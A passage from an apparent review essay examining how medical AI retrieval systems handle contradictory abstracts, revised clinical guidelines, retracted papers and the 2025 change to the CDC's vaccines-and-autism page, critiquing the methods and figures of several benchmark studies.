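Every model scored lowest with the most contradictory abstracts. Javadi and colleagues report an average fall of 18.2% from the most similar condition, but the average calculated from the scores in the table is about 12%. Mixtral's score fell the most, by 20%, while Falcon3's fell by 4%. The score of Med-LLaMA3, the only model in the group with medical fine-tuning, still fell by 14%.

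### How much of the fall is due to contradiction

About three quarters of the drop in ROUGE-1 also occurs when the abstracts disagree least. Averaged over the five models, the score is 0.131 with the most similar abstracts, 0.118 with the least contradictory and 0.114 with the most contradictory. The last two scores differ by less than 4%.

The ranking formula suggests why. The "most similar" score combines similarity with a penalty for repetition and a term for the publication year:

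*S*(*d*) = 0.7 × [0.7 × cos(*q*, *d*) − 0.3 × *m*(*d*)] + 0.3 × *τ*(*d*)

Here *m*(*d*) is the abstract's similarity to its closest neighbour in the pool. Javadi and colleagues call *τ*(*d*) a "temporal diversity" score, but it runs from 0 for the oldest year in the pool to 1 for the newest, so it rewards recent papers rather than a spread of dates. An abstract from the newest year gains 0.30 in overall score over one from the oldest, as much as it would gain from a 0.61 increase in cosine similarity with the question. Abstracts about the same medicine are unlikely to differ that much in their similarity to the question, so publication date probably determines much of the ranking.

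The other two conditions select abstracts from the pool without regard to the question or the date. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing relevant or recent abstracts, and the study has no condition that separates these causes. It also has no condition that supplies only old abstracts, so it cannot measure the harm from outdated evidence.

The contradiction detector may also find too many contradictions. By the researchers' counts, 56% of the abstracts had an average contradiction score of at least 0.6, and it seems unlikely that so many truly contradict most of the others in their pools. Taking the highest probability among many sentence pairs makes false alarms likely. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of pairs, comparing 20 independent pairs from two abstracts would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Two sentences may also seem to conflict because they describe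 different doses or patients. Javadi and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence-level method can miss contradictions between whole documents, but they report no human check of the contradictions it found.

They also conclude that abstracts of intermediate relevance are the most likely to conflict, because the largest group of highly contradictory abstracts (5,492) had middling *S* scores. But most abstracts of every kind had middling scores. The share in the top contradiction band was 29% for low *S* scores, 30% for middling ones and 26% for the highest.

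ROUGE-1 is a weak test of medical accuracy. Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "Do not take this medicine with alcohol." The dangerous answer "Take this medicine with alcohol" shares five of its words and scores 0.83 on the usual version of ROUGE-1, while the correct answer "Avoid drinking while on these tablets" scores 0. The leaflets also use plain language and cover practical matters that research abstracts often leave out, which probably helps explain why all the scores are low. The researchers told the models to answer "Insufficient evidence" when the abstracts did not suffice. That answer can be right when studies conflict, but it would score close to zero.

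Knapp's essay cites this study for a drop in "accuracy" of up to 20%, but that figure is the drop in Mixtral's word overlap. The study did not measure how many answers were right.

### Models given both sides

A cleaner test comes from Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*. They collected 920 cases, each with a yes-or-no health question, an answer backed by scientific evidence, and two real documents that take opposite sides. The documents average 2,347 words, far longer than Ahmed and colleagues' one-line recommendations. The models answered with no document, with one, or with both in either order. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the eight models:

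| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would score higher than Llama did when given both documents, in either order. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training, did far better than the original when the documents disagreed. This contrasts with Med-LLaMA3's result in the leaflet study.

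With GPT-4o, a correct document largely offset the effect of an incorrect one when the correct document came first. Accuracy was 13 points lower when the incorrect document came first. Order had little effect on Meditron3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the correct document last. A system that orders passages by similarity could therefore lose accuracy with some models if it places an older paper before a new trial in the prompt. The study does not test this directly, because its documents differ in correctness, not age.

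### Filtering out contradictions

Javadi and colleagues recommend contradiction-aware filtering, which would detect conflicts before the model writes its answer. A filter that simply discards the most contradictory papers could do harm after a reversal. In the stent example, suppose any older paper and any trial have a contradiction score of 0.9, and papers on the same side score 0.1. Each trial conflicts with ten papers and agrees with one:

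*C̄*(trial) = (10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.83

Each older paper conflicts with two and agrees with nine:

*C̄*(older paper) = (2 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.25

The filter would remove both trials and leave ten papers in agreement. The model's answer would be consistent and out of date.

A safer filter also considers the quality of each study. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores articles from 1 to 7 by publication type and adds up to one point for recency. A language model then rates each study's methods, including randomisation and possible bias. The system also calculates how much disagreement among the articles would fall if it left each one out. It drops an article that causes a lot of disagreement, unless its reliability score is above a set threshold. The system could therefore keep a well-run trial even if most papers contradicted it, provided the threshold is not too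 high.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 11.4 percentage points on medical exam questions. The largest gain was for Llama-3.0-8B, which scored 44.0% with the method and 32.6% with evidence the method had not processed. It scored 38.7% without any evidence, so the gain over not using retrieval was 5.3 points. All four models were small, and the questions did not focus on reversals.

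Other research systems use similar rules:

- *M-Eval* (2025) gives systematic reviews and meta-analyses 7 points and randomised trials 6, then adds 1.0 for the most recent article and 0.8 for the next. Before any further adjustment, a new trial scores 7.0 and a slightly older meta-analysis 7.8, so the rule could favour a meta-analysis that the trial had just contradicted.
- *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a re-ranker that lets the grade of evidence decide between passages of similar relevance.
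- *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) limits PubMed searches to a range of publication years. This excludes old studies whether or not they are still valid.

Commercial tools may already do something similar. In a comment on Knapp's essay, a regular user of OpenEvidence described giving the essay to the service and asking about its methods. According to the reply, OpenEvidence prioritizes guidelines and major journals, takes study design and publication date into account, and points out disagreements in the literature. By the same account, it could miss a debate if the question did not lead it to retrieve the opposing studies.

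If this description is accurate, Knapp's criticism of plain similarity ranking applies less to OpenEvidence than to a basic system. But the description comes from a machine-written reply, not company documentation. A language model may not have access to the code that ranks its sources, and the user had just shown it an article listing the features a good system should have. The reply also gives no weights or test results. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, published their scoring steps and formulas, which other researchers can check against real reversals.

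## Updated guidelines that models only partly follow

Even when the retriever finds the current guideline and no conflicting older document, the model may leave out a condition, overstate the recommendation or keep part of the old rule in its advice. To measure how often this happens, Zeng and colleagues built ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 real changes in medical guidelines, and tested 14 models with the updated text in the prompt.

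### From an old recommendation to a new one

ChronoEvo draws on 3,411 guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled, each a series of editions by one organisation on one topic. Zeng and colleagues identified 379 updates for which they had the full text of both editions. GPT-5 compared the two texts and extracted 1,849 changed recommendations. In a separate pass, it dropped 140 that it could not confirm.

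The remaining changes are of 12 types. The largest is additions (541), where the new edition covers something the old one did not. The others are removals; replacements; changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation; expansions and restrictions of the patient group; changes to thresholds, doses or schedules, diagnosis, monitoring and procedures; and a small miscellaneous group.

The design has three conditions:

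- With no guideline, the model receives only the clinical topic and gives current guidance from memory.
- With the old recommendation only, the model also receives that recommendation and its year, and again has to give current guidance.
- With full evidence, the model receives the old recommendation and passages from the new edition, each with its year, and has to update the recommendation.

GPT-5 graded the full-evidence answers. An answer recognises a revision if it reflects the main direction of the change, and it is clinically correct if it is consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporates the revision only if it includes every clinically important part, such as the patient group, threshold, dose, schedule and strength. The models were not asked whether the guidance had changed, and GPT-5 judged recognition from their advice.

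### A change in rectal cancer care

Guan and colleagues print in full a real guideline revision that shows the difference between recognising a change and incorporating it. In some patients with rectal cancer, treatment before surgery leaves no detectable tumour. Doctors call this a clinical complete response. Under a "watch and wait" strategy, they monitor these patients closely instead of operating.

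The 2021 edition of a Spanish guideline did not formally recommend watch and wait, reserving it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. According to the 2025 edition, patients with a well-documented complete response have comparable cancer outcomes with watch and wait and with surgery, and doctors should present watch and wait to them as an option.

These invented answers show how a model could handle the revision, with the grades that Zeng and colleagues' criteria would probably give:

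| Answer | Recognised | Fully incorporated | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and wait is now an accepted option in rectal cancer. | Yes | No | Omits the need for a complete response |
| After a well-documented complete response, patients should have watch and wait instead of surgery. | Yes | No | Turns an option into the preferred treatment |
| After a well-documented complete response, patients may have watch and wait within a clinical trial. | Doubtful | No | Keeps the old restriction |
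| After a well-documented complete response, doctors should offer watch and wait as an alternative to surgery. | Yes | Yes | None |

The first answer could do the most harm, because a patient who still has a tumour might forgo an operation. The problem would also be easy to miss, because the answer follows the current edition and contains no outdated advice.

### Results from 14 models

All 14 models recognised far more revisions than they fully incorporated. These are the percentages for seven of them with full evidence:

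| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, still gave incomplete answers to about 380 of the 1,709 revisions and clinically incorrect answers to about 140. Larger models did better overall, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation barely narrowed. For example, it was 1.5 percentage points smaller for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-4B, a difference that could be due to chance. Medical training gave no clear advantage. MedGemma-27B scored slightly below the similarly sized Qwen3-32B on full incorporation.

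Most incomplete answers did not repeat the old advice. Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 41.5% were incomplete and 5.9% retained outdated guidance, so outdated guidance can account for at most about one in seven incomplete answers. Common errors included missing details or conditions, the wrong strength and the wrong patient group.

The design of the test may have made the gap larger. The researchers asked for a direct and concise recommendation but marked answers down for missing parts. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of the new recommendation roughly halved the odds that a model fully incorporated it. The models also received supporting passages from the new edition, not the reference recommendation that GPT-5 used for grading, so they had no way to find details that appeared only in the reference.

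GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was 31.4 points, compared with 32.3 when GPT-5 graded them.

An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon also checked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 277 answers (92.3%) recognised the revision, 156 (52.0%) fully incorporated it and 238 (79.3%) were clinically correct. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient, judging that 57.3% of the same answers fully incorporated the revision. The sample included 50 extra cases from selected types of change, 20 of them replacements, so its percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark.

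The physicians graded 61 of the 144 incomplete answers (42%) as clinically incorrect, compared with only one of the 156 complete answers. The other 83 incomplete answers left something out or altered it without making the advice wrong.

### What the old recommendation does on its own

Zeng and colleagues' article gives results only for the full-evidence condition, so it cannot show how often models repeat an old recommendation when they are given nothing newer, or how much the new passages improve their answers.

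The article does include a measure of how far each answer moved towards the new wording:

*G* = F1(answer, new) − F1(old, new)

Here F1 measures the word overlap between two texts, from 0 to 1. If a model copied the old recommendation, *G* would be 0. For Qwen3-4B, *G* averaged 0.276 and was positive for 90.2% of revisions, which suggests that the model used the new evidence. But the baseline is the old recommendation itself, not an answer that a model wrote after reading it, so a model that already knew the new guidance could also score above 0 without the new passages.

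The closest substitute is the test by Ahmed and colleagues, in which four open models received only an outdated recommendation and abandoned 66% to 91% of their correct medical answers. Those rates are probably higher than ChronoEvo's old-recommendation condition would produce, because Ahmed and colleagues told the models to follow the document, whereas Zeng and colleagues asked for current guidance.

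### Which changes are hardest

Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognised 69 of the 73 replacements but fully incorporated only 30 (41.1%), whereas it fully incorporated 54 of the 75 removals (72.0%). This difference makes sense because a removal only requires the model to withdraw the old advice, while a replacement also requires it to state every part of the new advice.

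The evidence for a general ranking is weaker. Differences in full incorporation across all 12 types were not statistically significant. Replacements had lower odds of full incorporation than additions after the researchers adjusted for factors such as text length, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The type of change had a clearer effect on whether outdated guidance remained in the answer. Qwen3-4B retained some in 10.7% of answers about changes in strength or certainty (16 answers), 10.6% of those about expanded patient groups (11) and 9.2% of those about restricted groups (6), compared with 3.0% for additions. After adjustment, the odds for the first three types were 3.5 to 4.4 times those for additions, and these differences remained significant after the correction. However, the counts for these three types are small.

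Part of the contrast may come from the additions, because an old edition that does not cover a subject contains little outdated advice for a model to repeat. When the strength of a recommendation or its patient group changes, the treatment often stays the same. The revision may only replace "may" with "should" or move an age limit, so an answer can describe the right treatment but give the old strength or age limit.

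Similar wording in the old and new recommendations does not seem to be why models retain outdated guidance. Overlap was not significantly associated with this error, and revisions with more overlap were more likely to be complete.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-4B gave the new evidence too little weight. They repeated the test with an instruction to prioritise the new evidence over conflicting or outdated guidance. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%.

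Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that chance could explain. An instruction to prefer the new guideline can remove an old restriction from an answer, but it does not specify which of the new guideline's conditions the answer must include. The researchers did not report testing a prompt that asked for each condition separately.

### Questions about particular editions

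Guan and colleagues used the same guideline histories to build TempoMed-Bench, the set of 721 multiple-choice questions on which GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time. To assemble the histories, they collected 23,195 articles with the word "guideline" in the title or article type from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text papers. They then used a language model to remove articles that were not official guidelines and search the rest for references to earlier editions.

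The next step was to extract recommendations that had changed between editions. Both editions had to address the same disease, patients and decision, and a second check rejected pairs that did not match. These rules exclude recommendations with no earlier counterpart, which make up almost a third of ChronoEvo. The options for each question are the current recommendation, the earlier one, two plausible alternatives and "I do not know."

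One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and fatty liver disease. The 2022 Korean guideline defined obesity in adults as a BMI of 25 or more, so she did not qualify. The 2024 edition also requires a measure of excess body fat, such as waist circumference, and then an assessment of related illness. She has clinical obesity under this edition, according to the benchmark's answer key. To test knowledge of the earlier edition, the researchers changed only the year in the question from 2024 to 2022.

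A model could score low on the current-edition questions without preferring outdated advice. GPT-4o chose the current option 45.0% of the time, "I do not know" 36.7% of the time and the outdated option 7.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher, at 54.9%, but chose the outdated option 25.3% of the time.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether models could identify when guidance had changed. For guidelines with exactly two editions, they asked about the old and new recommendations separately for every year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers to both would switch in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did this in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1's in 1.8%, and those of the three smaller models never did. In 78.2% of cases, GPT-5's answers followed none of the patterns that the researchers defined as consistent.

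### Why search agents helped so little

The researchers then gave two of the models access to search. ToolUniverse is a collection of biomedical tools that includes PubMed search, and Biomni is a general-purpose biomedical agent. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and search tool | Current edition | Earlier edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
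| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The scores without search are higher than in the main comparison, perhaps because that comparison also included versions with reordered or relabelled options.

The largest gain from search, 14.14 percentage points, came on questions about earlier editions, where GPT-5 did poorly without search. On questions about current editions, which matter most to patients, search changed accuracy by between −3.15 and +5.6 points.

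Guan and colleagues attribute the limited gains mainly to conflicts among the retrieved documents. They print the search record for one question, about follow-up after drug treatment for a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. The agent found the right 2022 guideline but still answered incorrectly.

This failure seems to have a simpler explanation, because the agent did not open the full guideline at any point in the record. Its first search, of PubMed guidelines, returned nothing. When it later requested the correct guideline from PubMed, it received only the abstract, which contains no follow-up schedule. Web searches returned short extracts, and in one of them a sentence about follow-up was jumbled together with what appears to be the reference list.

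The agent identified the right document but did not retrieve the passage it needed, so this looks more like a search error than a reading error. The passage should have been available, because the benchmark uses only guidelines with full text in PubMed Central. It is unclear from one example how many failures had this cause, but the example shows that finding a guideline's title or abstract should not count as successful retrieval.

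### Training models to reject old advice

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether training could help models use a current corpus. Their benchmark, DriftMedQA, contains 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines, each paired with an "outdated" version that the researchers invented, for example by changing a blood-sugar threshold. A language model turned the pairs into 4,290 patient scenarios, and seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each one.

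GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Its average of 65% was the highest in the study, yet a model that endorsed every recommendation would have scored 50%. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the altered recommendations, but its overall score implies that it endorsed no more than about 40% of the current ones.

Wu and colleagues then added retrieval from a corpus that held only the 195 current recommendations. The system supplied two passages for each scenario and found the right one 92% of the time. With retrieval, every model endorsed more of the current advice, but Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B became worse at rejecting the altered advice. When Llama-3-8B endorsed at least one version in a pair, it endorsed both 45% of the time without retrieval and 70% with it. These two models may have endorsed altered advice because the retrieved passage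 covered the same subject, even though the threshold or patient group differed.

The researchers also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Combined with retrieval, this training reduced Llama-3-8B's rate of double endorsement to 26%. Ministral-8B's rate fell from 34% with neither method to 10% with both. The combination also gave the best overall scores for all three models that received the training.

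However, the researchers trained the models on the same 195 pairs they had used to create the test scenarios, until the models had memorised every pair. The result shows that the models could apply memorised changes to new scenarios, but not that they would handle a later revision without more training.

The altered recommendations are also a poor substitute for real outdated guidance, because no guideline body ever issued them. The published version of the paper calls the benchmark ConflictMedQA and describes the altered advice as "incorrect" instead of outdated.

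### Choosing an answer and writing a recommendation

ChronoEvo's results seem to conflict with those of Ahmed and colleagues, whose models corrected 97% to 100% of their errors when given current evidence. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With current evidence in Ahmed and colleagues' test, the 8B model gave the current answer to 86 of the 87 medical questions and the 70B model to all 87. In ChronoEvo, they fully incorporated 50.7% and 59.6% of revisions, respectively.

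Most of the difference probably comes from the task. Ahmed and colleagues gave models a one-line recommendation to follow, and the judge checked only which of two reference answers each response matched. Zeng and colleagues gave models guideline passages together with the old recommendation, and an answer counted as complete only if it included every important part of the new recommendation.

ChronoEvo's recognition rates are more comparable to Ahmed and colleagues' figures, because both measure whether an answer follows the general direction of the new guidance. The recognition rates were 87.4% and 94.1% for the two Llama models, much nearer to those figures.

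In the rectal cancer example, a judge choosing between the 2021 and 2025 recommendations would probably accept "watch and wait is now an accepted option" as current, even though it omits the requirement that the patient have a complete response. An evaluation can catch this omission only if it checks the patient group separately from the treatment.

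## Retracted papers and altered official pages

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes only a notice giving the reasons, whereas a guideline body that changes its advice publishes a new edition that a system can retrieve in place of the old one. The retracted paper stays in circulation with its original abstract and conclusions, so a retriever can match it to questions as easily as before.

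A 2010 study of hepatitis B vaccination shows how slow retraction can be. It reported that boys vaccinated in their first month had three times the odds of an autism diagnosis compared with boys vaccinated later or not at all. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*, a reader told the journal in June 2024 about problems with the study. The journal retracted it on 21 May 2026, after an independent statistical review. The notice describes "fundamental methodological flaws," including a sample with only 31 cases of autism and a conclusion that wrongly suggested causation. Neither author agreed with the retraction.

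For almost two years after the complaint, a search for retractions would have found nothing wrong with the study.

### How a system can miss a retraction

A corpus downloaded in April 2026 would contain the hepatitis B study without any warning until someone updated the corpus. Other versions of a paper can remain unmarked after the publisher marks its own. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) notes that researchers post copies of their papers on preprint servers and other websites.

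Many publishers, including Nature and the BMJ, issue the retraction notice as a separate article linked to the paper, so a RAG system has to find both. A question about hepatitis B vaccination and autism will closely match the study's abstract, but a notice about sample size and statistical methods may rank too low to reach the model. Unless the developer has stored the link between the two, the model may receive the study without the notice.

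Publishers also use labels such as "correction," "erratum," "expression of concern" and "retracted" inconsistently and for many different reasons, so software cannot treat every label as a withdrawal. Retraction Watch, which reports on retractions, compiles a database of them by hand. Its cofounder, Ivan Oransky, does not call the database comprehensive, because an accurate and complete one would take more resources than anyone has.

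The librarian Aaron Tay tested academic search tools on two papers from 2020 that journals later retracted, and reported the results in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Critics had discussed one paper widely but had hardly discussed the other. Ai2 Scholar QA, a research tool from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, mentioned the retraction of the widely discussed paper but summarised the other without a warning. Tay suspects that the tool had relied on comments in later articles that cited the widely discussed paper.

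Another tool, Undermind, did the reverse. Tay traced this to Undermind's metadata, the descriptive record stored with each paper. Of the two papers, only the obscure one had the word "RETRACTED" in its recorded title.

Scite Assistant and Primo Research Assistant both summarised a paper without mentioning its retraction, even though their records marked it as retracted. The software may not have passed the retraction label to the model, or the model may have received it and left it out, which would be a reading error.

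Uploaded files bypass the corpus and any filter on it. Tay gave several tools a PDF of a retracted paper, first with no visible sign of the retraction and then with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. ChatGPT and Gemini summarised both versions without a warning. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers only from the user's documents, also tended to miss the stamp unless Tay asked directly whether the paper was retracted. Missing the retraction in the unmarked file is a source error, because the file lacks that information, while missing the stamp is closer to a reading error. These were informal trials with very few papers, none chosen to test medical advice.

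### What models remember about retractions

Without a retraction label, language models often fail to recognize that a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted much attention online, and journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models still described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted, and all three were wrong about the same 125 papers.

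The prompt may have made the results worse. It told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many of their answers explained that the text contained no sign of a retraction. With a different prompt, the models might have drawn more on what they had learned in training.

In a comparison set of 34,070 papers, the models wrongly described a paper as retracted in only about 0.1% of usable answers. The set accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full text of these papers, they answered correctly in eight of nine cases. Three papers are too few for a firm estimate, but the models seem to have identified retractions far better from the label than from memory. Tay's tools overlooked an even more obvious mark, possibly because Tay mostly asked for summaries, whereas Thelwall asked directly about retraction.

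### Fifteen retracted articles and nine tools

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of working products. It used the ten most cited retracted articles listed by Retraction Watch and the five retracted closest to 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical, including a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism.

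The researchers put five questions about each article to nine free tools:

1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the article, identified by title and authors.
4. Is the article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

They asked every question twice, and two researchers rated the answers. Vague criticism, such as calling a paper "controversial," counted as wrong. The main measure was the number of articles for which a tool answered all five questions correctly. The table also shows how many of the 15 articles each tool included without a warning in its answers to the first two questions:

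| Tool | All five correct | In an overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three are products for scientific research, and they did worse than the general chatbots. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these products rely on fixed databases that their makers do not regularly update from sources such as PubMed, but they did not test this explanation. Answers also varied between attempts. For Consensus, the rating changed on 19 of the 75 repeated questions.

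Labenbacher and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care literature. They report in their preprint's abstract that it answered all five questions correctly for 2 of 13 articles. In the published article, they describe its performance as strong in the topic overviews but weak in identifying retracted articles.

A safe design can score poorly on the main measure. A service that removes every retracted paper from its corpus will not cite them in its overviews, but it may also be unable to summarise a retracted paper or confirm the retraction, and could then score zero out of 15. OpenEvidence's results are consistent with such a design, although the study did not establish how the service handles retractions. The same explanation does not work for SciSpace, which included more than half of the retracted articles in its overviews without a warning.

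The overview scores have the opposite weakness, because a tool passed if it left out the retracted article for any reason, including a failure to find it. The researchers later added a comparison group of articles that had not been retracted, and the tools found these in up to 90% of cases. But they tested newer versions of the tools, so the comparison does not measure how often the original versions missed articles by accident.

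None of the five questions asks for clinical advice. The fourth tests whether a tool recognises a retraction, and the fifth reveals the retraction. A doctor would more often ask how to treat a patient, without knowing that the answer relied on a retracted paper. The sample is also weighted towards famous retractions, which should be easier to recognise because more people have written about them. With only 15 articles, a difference of one or two between tools means little.

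### What tool makers have changed

The versions in this study date from mid-2025, and at least one company was already changing its product. In an earlier study, Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. MIT Technology Review reports that the answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Labenbacher and colleagues describe the same group's results very differently, reporting unacknowledged retracted studies in more than 70% of the prompts.

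Journalists at the magazine then used the 21 papers to test four research tools in June 2025. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 Scholar QA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus later added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers. Labenbacher and colleagues report using the July 2025 version of Consensus, so its score of zero may not reflect the full effect of this change.

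Elicit said it removed papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly research, and was still gathering other sources. The Allen Institute said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.

Better search can also increase the risk if a system does not check for retractions. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek's low figure may reflect a failure to find the papers rather than caution about using them.

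None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Newer models with web access may do better, since Tay found that the "Deep Research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini picked up the obscure retraction from a Retraction Watch post. This works only if someone has written about the retraction and the system searches for it.

Tay recommends that developers exclude retracted papers from retrieval by default. If a user needs one, for example to study the history of a claim, ordinary software should add the word "retracted" to the citation, and the model should receive the retraction notice along with the paper. Labenbacher and colleagues also favour excluding or clearly marking retracted papers in research tools, but note that a general chatbot may have good reasons to discuss them.

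A system that answers clinical questions can combine the two approaches. It can keep retracted papers out of the evidence for its advice but retain a record of each one, so that a doctor who asks about a paper by name learns that the journal retracted it. Both approaches require routinely checking the corpus against retraction databases.

### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

A filter that removes retracted papers would leave in place the documents that cite them, because those documents have not themselves been retracted. The 2010 hepatitis B study also appears on a web page about vaccines and autism from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported in July 2026 that the agency had revised the page that week, two months after the study's retraction,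 but had not removed the study.

The page had already undergone a far more serious change on 19 November 2025. The CIDRAP News article *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes the earlier wording, "Studies have shown that there is no link" between receiving vaccines and developing autism. The agency replaced this with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim." CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* says this is because studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism, and alleges that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

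Political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, made the change without input from the relevant CDC staff, according to officials quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later said he personally ordered it. A department spokesman, Andrew Nixon, defended the new text as a "common-sense update" in line with "transparency and gold standard science." He argued that studies had not definitively ruled out an association between vaccines and autism, and that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research on possible biological mechanisms.

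The scientific consensus is that vaccines do not cause autism. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* quotes Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who cites more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that Kennedy's investigation had not yet produced evidence of a link.

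The department's argument relies on a standard that research cannot meet, because no study can show that one thing does not cause another, as Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation told CBS News. The statement at the top of the page also covers vaccines in general, although the evidence differs by vaccine. The department quotes official reviews that found too little research to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. For the MMR vaccine, it acknowledges that reviews found no association, with a high strength of evidence.

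Many of the page's sentences are therefore hard to fault, even though its overall message is misleading. Software that checks each sentence of an answer against its source could approve an answer based on this page.

Cutting the page into passages can also separate its heading from the footnote that explains it. The page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism," followed by an asterisk, and a footnote at the very end says the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. A passage from the top of the page could contain both the heading and the text that contradicts it, but not the footnote. A model could then cite the same page for opposite answers, depending on which words it relied on.

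The July 2026 revision of the CDC page added a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism, but the page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026).

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether AI systems changed their answers after the CDC changed its page. A system that retrieves the page could repeat its claims, so the case is a potential harm rather than a documented one. The effect is hard to predict. Models often abandon a correct medical answer when a document contradicts it, but they are better at flagging implausible documents, and the claim that vaccines cause autism is widely debunked. However, the CDC's name could make models more willing to accept the claim.

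### When the newest official document is worse

The re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues built (half similarity, half recency, plus 0.1 for replacement language) can show how a sensible rule would treat the page. In this invented example, the collection runs from 2005 to 2025, the similarity scores are made up, and the question is whether vaccines cause autism. The study is a real one from 2019, which found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine in more than 657,000 children:

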